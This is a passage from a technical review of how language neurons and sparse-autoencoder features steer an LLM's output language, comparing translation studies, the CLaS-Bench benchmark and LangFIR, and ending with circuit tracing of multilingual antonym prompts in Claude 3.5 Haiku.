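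Chou and colleagues also traced the source of the features' activity by measuring how far the output of each attention head (one of several parallel parts of an attention block) points along a feature's direction. In layer 29, head 12 contributed far more than any other head to the feature for each language, but only on text in that language. Head 1 played a similar role in layer 23. In layers 30 to 33, most of the signal came from layer 29. A role for attention fits Deng and colleagues' finding that language features respond to context. The evidence is correlational, because the team did not disable the heads to test whether the features' activity fell.

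### Both methods on the same translation task

In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on the same three models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The target languages were German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. The task was again to translate an English sentence into an unnamed language, with 100 sentences per language from FLORES-200. As a baseline, they named the language in the prompt.

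They scored features much as Deng and colleagues did, but took the median activation over each sentence's tokens instead of the mean. A feature therefore scores zero on any sentence where it is active on fewer than half the tokens, which favours features that stay active throughout a text. They also used the score as the steering strength $\alpha$, so steering added roughly the amount by which the feature's activation normally differs between languages.

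The table averages their results over the five languages:

| Model | Accuracy: prompt | Accuracy: neurons | Accuracy: one feature | BLEU: prompt | BLEU: neurons | BLEU: one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 5% | 96% | 30.9 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97% | 25% | 91% | 34.8 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 45% | 91% | 30.7 | 11.2 | 14.8 |

Across all 15 combinations of model and language, a single feature switched the output language just over 92% of the time, compared with 25% for the neurons. The feature did better in every combination. The gap was smallest for German in Llama (97% to 80%) and largest for Japanese in Gemma 2 2B (98% to 0%). The feature also had higher BLEU scores than the neurons, though by much less in Llama than in Gemma, and prompting scored far higher than both.

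### How the best feature was chosen

The comparison favored the single feature. Zwirner and colleagues took the top three features in every layer, or 78 candidates per language in Gemma 2 2B, 96 in Llama and 126 in Gemma 2 9B. They steered with each candidate on the translation task and reported the feature with the highest sum of language accuracy and BLEU. They don't mention using a separate set of sentences to choose it. For the neurons, they describe no search over the number of neurons, the layers or the strength.

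Luck can explain only a small part of the gap. With 100 sentences, a true accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 points, so picking the best of about 80 equally good candidates would inflate the result by around 7 points. The search helped more by finding a layer where steering works. In all three models, features from later layers did much better than those from early ones, except for Chinese in Llama, where earlier layers did best. The neuron method edits whichever layers contain the best detectors, but a good detector may have little influence on the output, as Quirke and colleagues found for most of the German-detecting neurons in Pythia.

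Searching for a layer is legitimate if the final test uses new text, but the search takes extra work and can improve results, and the neuron method did not use one. *Multilingual Steering by Design* makes a related criticism, that earlier feature steering gives no way to predict where in the model to intervene.

An earlier experiment by the same group shows how much the choice of feature matters. In March 2025, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Tool for Steering the Output Language*, compared neurons and features on the same kind of translation task in Gemma 2 2B. Language accuracy in the two studies was:

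| Language | Neurons, 2025 | Neurons, 2026 | Feature, 2025 | Feature, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3% | 5% | 14% | 97% |
| French | 14% | 14% | 74% | 92% |
| Spanish | 6% | 4% | 77% | 96% |
| Chinese | 24% | 3% | 74% | 96% |
| Japanese | 34% | 0% | 4% | 98% |

In the 2025 study, features averaged 49% and neurons 16%, though neurons scored higher on Japanese. Both methods produced poor text, with BLEU scores no higher than 2.1. The researchers picked features by searching Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions for language names, then tuned each feature's strength by hand. In the 2026 study, the researchers chose features by their measured activations and by how well they steered. For Japanese, changing the feature and its strength shifted the result by 94 points, about as much as the gap between features and neurons in the 2026 study.

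This agrees with a more general result in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which found that SAE steering works much better when each feature's meaning is taken from labelled datasets rather than from a language model's descriptions. Even then, it did somewhat worse than prompting on AxBench, a general steering benchmark.

The neuron results also changed. Japanese fell from 34% to 0% and Chinese from 24% to 3%, with the same model and supposedly the same method. Neither paper explains why. Some detail of the setup must matter a good deal, and such an unstable baseline makes it hard to say how much better the features work than neurons.

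### Correct translations with a low score

Zwirner and colleagues attribute the steered models' loss of BLEU mainly to a failure to stop, rather than to bad translation. They read the outputs and found that steered models usually translated the sentence correctly and then kept writing. After a German translation, for example, the model wrote "English:" and continued in English about the same news story. After a French one, it repeated "2." until it reached the length limit.

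Most of the BLEU lost under feature steering could come from outputs that continue past the end of the translation. The team scored the first 128 tokens of each output. If a translation takes 40 tokens and the other 88 match nothing in the reference, the share of matching word sequences falls to about 31% of what it would have been, and BLEU falls roughly in proportion. The measured drop was similar. On average, BLEU under feature steering was 37% of BLEU under prompting. Scoring only the first line of each output would have tested this explanation directly.

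However, the translations had some errors. The German example begins "Auf Montag" instead of "Am Montag", and the Spanish one leaves out a reflexive pronoun. It is hard to tell from BLEU whether the prompted translations had fewer such errors.

The neurons, by contrast, had low BLEU scores mainly because most of their outputs were in the wrong language. In Llama, neurons produced French only 58% of the time but scored 18.0, compared with 22.6 for a feature that produced French 99% of the time. If outputs in the wrong language contributed little to these scores, the neurons' French outputs scored about 30 and the feature's about 23. So the neuron method may do less harm to the text when it succeeds in switching the language.

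This estimate is rough, partly because fastText counts each output as either in the target language or not, so language accuracy misses partial switches. When Chinese neurons were used to switch Llama's output language, its outputs scored 5.6 on average, although fastText counted only 1% of them as Chinese. One good translation in 100 could not produce that average, so many of the other outputs probably mixed Chinese with English.

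### Answering in another language than the question

Translation prompts already suggest that the output should be in another language, so Zwirner and colleagues also tried a task where the prompt favors an English answer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B an English passage and question from the MLQA dataset and tried to make it answer in German, Spanish or Chinese. GPT-4 judged the answers to 100 questions per language. The team reused the three best features from the translation task and again reported results for the best one.

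| Language | Method | Answers in the target language | Correct, out of all answers | Correct, out of those in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Feature | 38% | 27% | 71% |
| German | Prompt | 36% | 27% | 75% |
| German | Both | 84% | 60% | 71% |
| Spanish | Feature | 80% | 44% | 55% |
| Spanish | Prompt | 29% | 18% | 62% |
| Spanish | Both | 95% | 64% | 67% |
| Chinese | Feature | 82% | 46% | 58% |
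| Chinese | Prompt | 20% | 13% | 65% |
| Chinese | Both | 96% | 55% | 57% |

Combining steering with a prompt worked best in all three languages. Steering alone clearly beat prompting in Spanish and Chinese but not in German, although the German feature had reached 97% on translation. A feature's success on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict its success on another. This task also tests the features more fairly than translation did, since the team chose from three candidates instead of 96.

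The fourth column is the product of the third and the fifth, so it counts every answer in the wrong language as wrong. The gains in that column come almost entirely from the model answering in the right language more often. Among answers in the right language, steering alone did slightly worse than prompting each time, but the prompted figure for Chinese is based on only 20 answers.

Zwirner and colleagues suggest that steering amplifies the model's response to the instruction. A simpler account, in which steering and the instruction have independent effects, fits the German results about as well. Suppose the model would answer in German 5% of the time with neither steering nor the instruction, and that each multiplies the odds by about 11. Either one alone would then give 37%, and both together would give 87%, close to the observed 84%. The 5% is an assumption, because the study did not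 report results with neither.

The prompt was probably weaker than it could have been, because Llama 3.1 8B here is the base model, which is not trained to follow instructions, and the instruction was a note in brackets after the word "Answer". Samples in a companion paper, *Improving SAE-based Language Steering with Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zwirner, Hu and colleagues), show the model answering correctly and then continuing with a made-up question and note. Steering would have less room to improve on a chat model given a clear instruction.

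The experiment did not test neurons. Kojima and colleagues' results suggest that neurons might help less than features, since adding German neurons to a German prompt lowered the quality of translations that were already in German. But nobody has tested features combined with such a prompt on translation, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### Many features at once

Andrylie and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 1B with all the features specific to a language, in every layer, using their suppression formula with a positive $\alpha$. The model generated 100 texts from an empty prompt at each steering strength, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the language had changed and whether the text was coherent.

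Stronger steering produced the target language more often, but it also produced more text that was incoherent or only partly coherent. Many of the switches were partial. With one random seed, the unsteered model wrote an English request for Python code, and steering toward Spanish turned this into a mix of English and Spanish that included "the 5 cities con más lluvia". Steering toward German produced Python that looked functional, with English keywords and a German sentence inside the quotation marks, as a German programmer might write it.

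GPT-4.1 counted a text as changed if it contained a single meaningful unit from another language, even a suffix. This criterion is much easier to meet than fastText's, so the success rates are not comparable with those of Zwirner and colleagues.

Andrylie and colleagues did not repeat the writing test with neurons, but they measured how activating each kind of unit changes perplexity. At $\alpha = 0.1$, activating Portuguese features raised perplexity from 25 to about 348 on Spanish text and from 21 to about 161 on Italian, but only from 24 to 31 on German. Perplexity on Portuguese itself fell slightly. Activating Portuguese neurons at the same setting raised perplexity on Spanish by only 2, so the features evidently have a much stronger effect. This is mostly desirable for switching languages, since a model switched to Portuguese should assign low probability to Spanish text. The smaller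 rise on German also suggests that German text is harder to divert into Portuguese than Spanish text is.

### Features as a gate

Steering at every token can damage text that needs no change. Deng and colleagues avoided some of this damage by using features only to decide when to steer. They steer with an ordinary steering vector, the difference between the two languages' average activations. To switch the output from French to Japanese, they add the vector only at tokens where the top two French features are active. Once the model is writing Japanese, those features should mostly become inactive and the steering should stop.

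They gave models a text in one language and tried to make them continue it in another. A plain vector worked worse when applied to several layers, so they used it in one layer and compared it with the gated version in three. These are averages over the nine languages in their results:

| Model | Success: plain vector | Success: gated vector | Loss on other languages: plain | Loss on other languages: gated |
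|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 89% | 89% | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84% | 88% | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 90% | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The gate's clearest benefit is less damage to other languages. With it, the success rate rose from 77% to 91% for Chinese in Llama but fell from 88% to 78% for Thai. Deng and colleagues did not test language neurons or a simple classifier as the gate, though either might also have worked.

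Some or most of the features' lead over neurons could come from where each method edits the model. Features and the plain vector both edit the residual stream, as most steering methods do according to *LangFIR*, whereas the neuron method changes thousands of smaller terms inside the layers. The plain vector switched the language 84% to 89% of the time, though it does nothing to separate concepts beyond subtracting two averages. The tasks differ, so these figures cannot be compared directly with the 92% for features on translation. Zwirner and colleagues attribute the features' lead to a cleaner separation of concepts, and *Neural FOXP2* (2026) similarly calls sparse features a "cleaner causal handle" than neurons. However, neurons steer better than features in CLaS-Bench, a benchmark by Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues.

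## Why steering benchmarks disagree about neurons and features

When Zwirner and colleagues steered translations, a single dictionary feature switched the output language far more often than language neurons did. *CLaS-Bench* (January 2026) reports the opposite. On the instruction-tuned version of one of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B, neurons score 80 out of 100 and dictionary features score 42. Both results can be right because the two studies use the same names for different neuron methods and different feature methods.

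### The CLaS-Bench results

The benchmark has 70 open-ended questions, such as a request to explain the basics of quantum computing, in each of 32 languages. Native speakers corrected the machine translations. For each target language, the model has to answer all 2,240 questions (70 × 32) in that language. Only the prompting baselines name the target language in the question, so in the other conditions steering alone has to cause the switch.

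Gurgurov and colleagues score the answers in two ways. Language accuracy, $F$, again relies on fastText. Relevance, $R$, comes from another language model, Qwen3 8B, which rates each answer from 0 (unrelated or gibberish) to 2 (relevant and coherent). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low:

$$S = \frac{2FR}{F+R}$$

The benchmark compares several kinds of edit:

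- **DiffMean** is the plain steering vector, the target language's average activation minus the source language's. The benchmark scales it to a fixed length and adds it to the residual stream at one layer.
- **SAE-DiffMean** does the same subtraction on the feature activations of a sparse autoencoder, then uses the decoder to turn the result into an edit to the residual stream.
- **LAPE neurons** are the neurons that fire mainly for one language. The edit pushes the target language's neurons toward their average activation on that language and sets the other languages' neurons to zero.
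- **A probe vector** is the direction that a linear classifier uses to recognise the target language.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, along with those for an English instruction such as "Respond in German":

| Method | Language accuracy | Relevance | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| LAPE neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| English instruction | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 |
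| Probe vector | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 |
| SAE-DiffMean | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 |

The last column combines the two average scores. Averaging the 32 languages' individual steering scores instead gives 82 for DiffMean, 78 for neurons and 38 for SAE-DiffMean, so the ranking of the methods does not change.

A method that did nothing would still score about 3% on language accuracy, because one question in 32 is already in the target language. SAE-DiffMean scored 3.2% for Tibetan, Georgian, Maltese and Swahili, so it had essentially no effect there. Relevance for those languages stayed between 79% and 86%, because it is scored regardless of the answer's language. The low average therefore comes mostly from failing to switch the language rather than from ruining the text, although relevance fell to 48% for Arabic.

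The prompting baseline looks suspiciously weak. When told to answer in English, Llama did so only 3.7% of the time, hardly more often than with no intervention. Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model also in the benchmark, followed the same instruction 89% of the time. On Aya, prompting scored highest overall (90.2), and neurons (84.2) slightly beat DiffMean (83.1). Aya has no public sparse autoencoder dictionary, so the poor result for features comes from a single model.

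### The same five languages, the opposite result

The number of languages could have caused the reversal, since the translation study covered only five. The benchmark includes all five, so the results can be compared directly. The table gives only language accuracy, so the difference between BLEU and relevance doesn't affect the comparison either.

| Language | Translation: neurons | Translation: one feature | *CLaS-Bench*: neurons | *CLaS-Bench*: SAE-DiffMean |
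|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 80% | 97% | 97% | 39% |
| Spanish | 65% | 98% | 92% | 45% |
| French | 58% | 99% | 97% | 54% |
| Japanese | 21% | 85% | 92% | 5% |
| Chinese | 1% | 74% | 97% | 84% |
| Average | 45% | 91% | 95% | 45% |

The averages are almost a mirror image, so neither the choice of languages nor the metric explains the reversal. Two things changed at once: neurons did much better in the benchmark, and features did much worse. These are the other differences between the studies, and how far anyone has tested them:

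| Difference | Zwirner and colleagues | *CLaS-Bench* | Evidence on its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature edit | One feature, the best of 96 | Average over the whole dictionary | Tested in part by *LangFIR* |
| Neuron edit | Kojima and colleagues' method | LAPE, with other languages' neurons switched off | Switching off tested; the two methods not compared |
| Layers with a dictionary | All 32 | Five | Inference |
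| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Inference |
| Task | Translate from English | Answer a question in another language | Tested in part, without neurons |

### One feature or the average of all of them

SAE-DiffMean does not depend on finding a clean French feature. It uses every feature whose average activation differs between the two languages. A short calculation shows what it can lose compared with ordinary DiffMean. An SAE splits each activation $x$ into a reconstruction and an error $e$:

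$$x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} + e$$

Take the average over target-language text ($T$) and over source-language text ($S$), and subtract. The constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ cancels:

$$\bar{x}_T - \bar{x}_S = W_{\text{dec}}\,(\bar{f}_T - \bar{f}_S) + (\bar{e}_T - \bar{e}_S)$$

The left side is DiffMean and the first term on the right is SAE-DiffMean, so before any scaling they differ only by the difference in average error between the two languages. Random errors on individual tokens average out, and errors that are equal in both languages cancel. But if the dictionary consistently misses something in French that it captures in English, the SAE-DiffMean vector lacks it, and the missing part may help make the model write French.

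Gurgurov and colleagues suggest reconstruction error as one reason for the poor result. Their procedure adds each token's error back after the edit, so the model does not lose information about its input text. The error can therefore do harm only through the steering vector.

The strength of the edit is another possible cause. The paper's text gives 15, the highest value tried, as the best strength for SAE-DiffMean, but its list of final settings gives 5. If the final run used 5, the edit may have been too weak.

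*LangFIR* provides the best test of averaging against selection. It ran both on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope dictionaries. SAE-DiffMean used the whole dictionary, while *LangFIR*'s own method used only features that passed its random-token filter. Both methods scaled their steering vectors to the same length before choosing a strength, and searched the same layers and strengths. The task was again to translate English into an unnamed language, this time with twelve languages and three datasets.

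The combined score multiplies language accuracy by the BLEU score of the outputs that are in the right language:

| Model | Score: SAE-DiffMean | Score: filtered features | Score: DiffMean | Accuracy: SAE-DiffMean | Accuracy: filtered features | Accuracy: DiffMean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.7 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 51% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.2 | 26.6 | 23.9 | 81% | 72% | 85% |
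| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7 | 23.4 | 22.2 | 11% | 68% | 74% |

On Llama, selecting features instead of averaging the whole dictionary (SAE-DiffMean) raised the score about fivefold. The same set of dictionaries can therefore look useless or competitive depending on how the features are used. This difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement between the two steering studies. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the search chose layers 24 and 31 for SAE-DiffMean but layers 12 and 18 for the filtered features.

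Averaging itself can work well. On both Gemma models, SAE-DiffMean came within a point of DiffMean, as the equation predicts when the average errors are similar across languages. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) similarly found that, across ten target languages, SAE vectors mostly performed on par with the difference in mean activations.

The Llama failure therefore suggests that Llama Scope's average reconstruction error differs substantially between languages. Scaling the activations incorrectly before they entered the dictionary could cause the same failure, but only if the filtered features remained usable. Selecting a few features would avoid the problem by discarding contributions that are only meaningful together with the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

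*LangFIR* also tested the effect of the filter alone. Keeping the features that respond to random tokens cut language accuracy on Llama about 18-fold, even after a new search for the best settings. The steering vector in this test used average activations on the target language without subtracting another language's, so it differs from SAE-DiffMean. Still, the result shows that features common to all text can easily swamp the few that carry the language.

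### Where the filtered features fail

The filtered features' lead over DiffMean on Llama depends on leaving zero scores out of the average. On Tatoeba, a collection of short sentences, the filtered features scored zero for Czech, Turkish, Chinese and Dutch, and the published average excludes those results. Including them lowers their average from 23.4 to 21.7, just below DiffMean's 22.2, and their language accuracy from 68% to 61%.

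Steering Llama with the filtered features failed for Dutch and Vietnamese on all three datasets. The features produced Dutch in 24% of outputs on FLORES+, 1% on WikiMatrix and none on Tatoeba. For Vietnamese, the figures were 34%, 2% and 2%. Llama can be steered into both languages, since DiffMean averaged 81% for Dutch and 74% for Vietnamese. The features also worked in Gemma 3 4B, with 79% for Dutch and 72% for Vietnamese. The problem seems to be Llama's dictionary or the settings used for Llama, rather than the languages.

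*LangFIR* chose the layer, strength and number of features using Chinese, Spanish, French and German, then used the same settings for all twelve languages. On FLORES+, the filtered features averaged 98% accuracy on those four languages and 66% on the other eight, while DiffMean averaged 97% and 89%. A feature may need more tuning for each language than DiffMean's plain average does.

The 98% result also helps settle a doubt about the translation study, which chose the best of 96 features without a separate test set. *LangFIR* used separate sentences for building the vectors, choosing the settings and testing, and still got very high accuracy with the same set of dictionaries and the same kind of prompt. The high success rate for features in widely spoken European languages is therefore not an artefact of choosing features on the test data.

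Features may also do less damage to the text than DiffMean. Average BLEU scores are hard to compare when methods succeed on different sentences, but this is less of a problem for French and German on FLORES+, where both methods switched Llama to the target language at least 98% of the time. The filtered features' combined score was 40.0 for French and 28.8 for German, compared with 30.0 and 20.2 for DiffMean. Naming the language in the prompt gave 42.2 and 30.3. For Spanish, features and DiffMean were level.

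*LangFIR* has no neuron baseline. Its closest substitute is a method by Zhong and colleagues that overwrites a few hundred coordinates of the residual stream. That method scored at most 7.6 on Llama, but those coordinates are not MLP neurons, so the result is weak evidence about how well LAPE would perform.

### Does English training data explain the failures?

Besides lacking features for some languages, a dictionary trained mainly on English may reconstruct activations in those languages poorly, because its limited number of active features is suited to English. This would contribute to the difference in average error between languages.

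*Multilingual Steering by Design* compares matched English-only and multilingual SAEs to test the effect of training language. The multilingual corpus covered 21 languages, including English, in equal amounts. Each corpus had 2.1 billion tokens, but training ran for only 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or about 123 million tokens. The multilingual SAEs were therefore trained on roughly 6 million tokens per language.

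The steering method was SAE-DiffMean. In the translation test, the prompt contained an English sentence and an instruction in one language, such as German, while the steering vector pushed toward another, such as Arabic. To succeed, the vector had to override the language of the instruction, which is harder than choosing a language when the prompt names none. The scores average every pairing of 20 languages, with about 1,000 sentences each. SpBLEU is a version of BLEU that works across scripts.

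| Model and layer | Accuracy: multilingual SAE | Accuracy: English-only SAE | Accuracy: public SAE | SpBLEU: multilingual SAE | SpBLEU: English-only SAE | SpBLEU: public SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | 54% | 52% | 45% | 24.8 | 24.9 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 23 | 24% | 22% | 25% | 19.7 | 18.9 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13 | 58% | 62% | 0.5% | 16.1 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
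| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 57% | 61% | 0.1% | 22.5 | 21.0 | 0.0 |

The paper concludes that multilingual training consistently improves steering, but the effect in these scores is small. On Gemma at layer 14, it raised accuracy by about two points and did not improve SpBLEU. On Llama, the English-only SAEs switched the language more often at four of the five layers tested, while the multilingual ones produced better translations at most layers. Results on summaries were also mixed. At layer 15 of Llama, the English-only SAE switched the language 44% of the time and the multilingual one 30%, but at layer 13 the figures were 59% and 66%.

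The pattern on Llama could come from the strength of the edits. In the paper, each vector was multiplied by a fixed number, 5 for Llama and 100 for Gemma, without first being scaled to a common length. If the English-only SAEs produced longer vectors, those vectors would switch the language more often and damage the text more. Repeating the comparison with vectors of equal length would test this.

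The English-only SAEs did far better than Llama Scope, which scored near zero at every layer, so English training data alone cannot explain Llama Scope's failure. Its vectors may also have been too strong at the fixed multiplier. Its SpBLEU score of 0.0 suggests that the text broke down completely, because even a translation left in the wrong language usually shares some names and numbers with the reference. The paper's own SAEs scored 3.8 or more at layer 25, where they almost never switched Llama's language.

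*Multilingual Steering by Design* reports that, at every layer, the average vectors for different languages are less distinct in Llama Scope's feature space than in the residual stream. The paper attributes this to English-heavy training text and the SAE's design. The result is consistent with the idea that language differences end up in the SAE's reconstruction error, and the matched experiment suggests that design matters more than training text.

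An SAE trained only on English can steer a model into Hindi because SAE-DiffMean does not need a Hindi feature, only a combination of features whose directions add up to roughly the right vector. English Wikipedia also contains many foreign names, titles and quotations. But the experiment did not test individual features, so English-only training may still seriously harm methods that need one clean feature per language.

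The results from *CLaS-Bench* do not follow the amount of text available in each language either. Its SAE-DiffMean vectors produced Japanese 5% of the time and Ukrainian 76% of the time, although Japanese is in the benchmark's highest resource category and Ukrainian is two levels lower.

### When one language becomes several features

Feature splitting, which probably explains why Spanish and English have so few language-specific features, also matters for steering. If a dictionary has several narrow French features and no broad one, steering with any one of them may push the model toward a particular style or vocabulary as well as toward French.

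Suppose that each of several French features has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the direction that makes the model write French, and that the rest of each feature's direction is unrelated to the others. Adding $n$ of them in equal amounts gives a vector whose similarity to the French direction is

$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64/n}}$$

This rises from 0.6 for one feature to 0.83 for four and 0.95 for sixteen, because the shared part adds up while the unrelated parts partly cancel. Splitting is therefore a problem mainly for methods that use one feature, and combining features can fix it. SAE-DiffMean combines them automatically, but it also brings in everything else that differs between the two sets of texts.

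Splitting does not seem severe for most languages in Llama Scope. *LangFIR* got high accuracy with only the strongest feature for each language, and adding the others helped modestly. English is probably the exception because its features are weak and scattered, but none of the feature studies on translation tried to steer into English. In the benchmark, SAE-DiffMean produced English only 36% of the time, compared with 96% for DiffMean and more than 99% for neurons.

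### Why the neurons did so much better

Dictionaries cannot explain the improvement in neurons, because steering neurons does not involve a dictionary. The translation study held neurons at their usual target-language values, following Kojima and colleagues. The LAPE edit also switches off neurons associated with other languages. Gurgurov and colleagues found that activating and deactivating neurons together worked better than activation alone.

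Suppressing the neurons for other languages probably matters most when the prompt would otherwise lead the model to answer in one of them. A model asked a question in Russian will normally answer in Russian, so suppressing its Russian neurons weakens that default as well as strengthening the alternative. This might also be why neurons worked so well for English, since an English-centred model may fall back on English once the neurons for other languages are suppressed.

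Switching off other languages is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Kojima and colleagues' method does something similar. Half of the neurons it holds fixed are reliably low on the target language. The methods also select neurons differently. In the benchmark, LAPE drew on 10 million tokens in each of 32 languages, while Kojima and colleagues used 500 texts in each of six. More languages make it easier to reject a neuron that responds to a whole language family. No study has compared the two methods on the same task and model, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes.

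The number of neurons seems to matter less within the range tested. Going from 1% to 5% of neurons improved the benchmark results only slightly. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so 5% is about 23,000, divided among 32 languages. However, Arora and colleagues found no single neuron that controlled the output language in a task that asks for antonyms in several languages, even though several neurons each separated Arabic from the other languages perfectly. The language neurons were numerous and spread through the model, and each may handle a small part of the work, such as producing one part of speech.

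Thousands of neurons can therefore match a good residual-stream vector at switching the language, but the benchmark's weak results for closely related languages suggest that many of these neurons are not specific to one language. Steering with neurons produced Danish 38% of the time and Norwegian 57%, while DiffMean exceeded 90% for both. LAPE's neurons overlap mainly within language families, so switching off Norwegian and Swedish neurons may also have switched off some needed for Danish. SAE-DiffMean did even worse, with 21% for Danish and 27% for Norwegian.

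Steering can also produce the right language without producing good text in it. Steering with neurons made Llama write Kazakh 71% of the time, but relevance was only 18%. A simple instruction had a higher steering score than either neurons or DiffMean for Kazakh, Georgian, Maltese, Swahili and Tibetan.

### Layers, instruction tuning and the task

The benchmark had dictionaries for only five of Llama's 32 layers: 4, 12, 18, 20 and 25. This probably lowered the SAE-DiffMean score only a little, because DiffMean did best at layer 20, which is one of the five, and single features in the translation study generally worked best in later layers. The equation above gives no reason to expect a missing layer to explain the 42-point gap with DiffMean.

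The effect of instruction tuning is harder to judge because no study has compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama on the same test. A tuned model may be more likely to answer in the user's language. That would make every kind of steering harder, but neurons and DiffMean both exceeded 80% accuracy, so it could explain the reversal only if it affected features more. The SAEs also differ, since Llama Scope covers the base model, while the benchmark used SAEs from a project on training them for instruction-tuned models.

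The task affects how well a feature works, as the German feature in the study by Zwirner and colleagues showed. But a second experiment in *LangFIR* suggests that the task does not determine which feature method is better. Models read an English passage and answered in one of five other languages, and their answers were scored by word overlap with a reference answer (F1). On Llama, SAE-DiffMean scored 11.1, below the unsteered model's 12.3, while filtered features scored 21.6 and DiffMean 20.7. On Gemma 3 4B, SAE-DiffMean was the best of the three at 22.5. The translation results were similar, with SAE-DiffMean failing on Llama and working on Gemma.

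Steering scores can differ widely between studies even for methods that use neither neurons nor a dictionary. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the direction that best separates two groups of activations. Used as a steering vector on Llama 3.1 8B, this direction had an average language accuracy of 62% in *LangFIR* and 14% in *CLaS-Bench*. The two studies used different tasks, languages, training samples and versions of the model. The 48-point gap is about as large as the changes in neuron and feature scores between the translation study and the benchmark, so some of those changes may be unrelated to which unit is cleaner.

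### Later comparisons

More recent work has not yet settled the question. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (August 2026) uses features to improve a model's answers in nine languages rather than to switch its output language. All four of its feature methods improved average accuracy over the baseline. The paper also applies its selection procedure directly to coordinates of the residual stream and tunes the strength separately for each language. This design is fairer than most because it selects features and coordinates by the same procedure and at the same location. However, like the coordinates in *LangFIR*, these coordinates are not MLP neurons.

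A direct test would compare LAPE neurons, Kojima and colleagues' neurons, a few selected features and SAE-DiffMean on the same model and questions, with plain DiffMean as the control. Each method would need the same search over layers and strengths, and a final test on questions not used in that search. None of the studies discussed here includes more than two of those four methods.

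## Language features in circuits traced through Claude and smaller models

Steering shows that a unit can change the output language, but not how a model normally determines it. Circuit tracing investigates this by following a single prediction back through the model to the words of the prompt. In March 2025, Anthropic published such a circuit for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model, using dictionary features. The research lab Transluce has since traced the same kind of task in Llama using ordinary neurons, which helps show whether dictionary features were necessary.

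### How an attribution graph works

The method in *Circuit Tracing* starts with a replacement model, in which the features of a cross-layer transcoder replace all the MLP blocks. For an 18-layer test model, a replacement using 10 million features matched the original's most likely next token on only about half of the test prompts, which excluded easy predictions.

To study one prompt, the researchers make the copy exact for that prompt. At every token and layer, they add back whatever the transcoder missed as an "error node". They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The input to every feature is then a plain sum:

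$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to a later feature $t$, and $h_t$ is the total input to $t$. The sum also includes contributions from the prompt's tokens and from the error nodes. Feature $t$ is active if $h_t$ exceeds its threshold.

Suppose a feature promoting the French word "grand" receives inputs of 3 from a feature for "large", 2 from a feature for French text and −1 from a feature for English text, for a total of 4. With a threshold of 2.5, the feature is active, but removing either the "large" input or the French input would switch it off, so producing the word depends on both the meaning and the language.

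An attribution graph is the network of all these contributions, from the prompt to the predicted word. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning the weakest ones typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group related features by hand.

The graph doesn't explain all of the computation. Error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so nobody can trace them further back. These errors are substantial in Haiku, where a transcoder with 30 million features still had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The attention patterns are also frozen, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

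The graph describes the copy, which might compute the right answer differently from the original. The researchers therefore change groups of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts. In general tests, the effects of an edit were similar in the two models after one layer, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. A predicted chain from an early language feature to the final word is therefore less certain than a predicted link between neighbouring layers.

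### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, so this circuit is a selected success. The three graphs are very similar, and their main parts are:

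- **The operand.** Early features on the word for "small" capture its connection with size.
- **The operation.** Middle-layer features become active at the last token when the model is about to give an antonym.
- **The language.** Features in the first few layers, also at the last token, mark the language of the context. Some respond to an opening quotation mark in a particular language, others to the beginning of a document in that language.

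The operand and operation features lead to shared features for "large". The language features then help select the English, French or Chinese word. The link from "antonym" to "large" seems to run through a change in where the model attends, which the graph cannot show. Lindsey and colleagues inferred this part from other evidence.

The shared groups contain 27 features, of which 20 are active on all three prompts, but only 10 appear in all three pruned graphs. Many features are therefore active in every language but important to the answer in only one or two. Activation measures such as LAPE do not capture this difference.

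*Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in 2024, had already found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to the same concept in several languages, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The Haiku study adds an account of how these shared features work with language-specific ones to produce a word.

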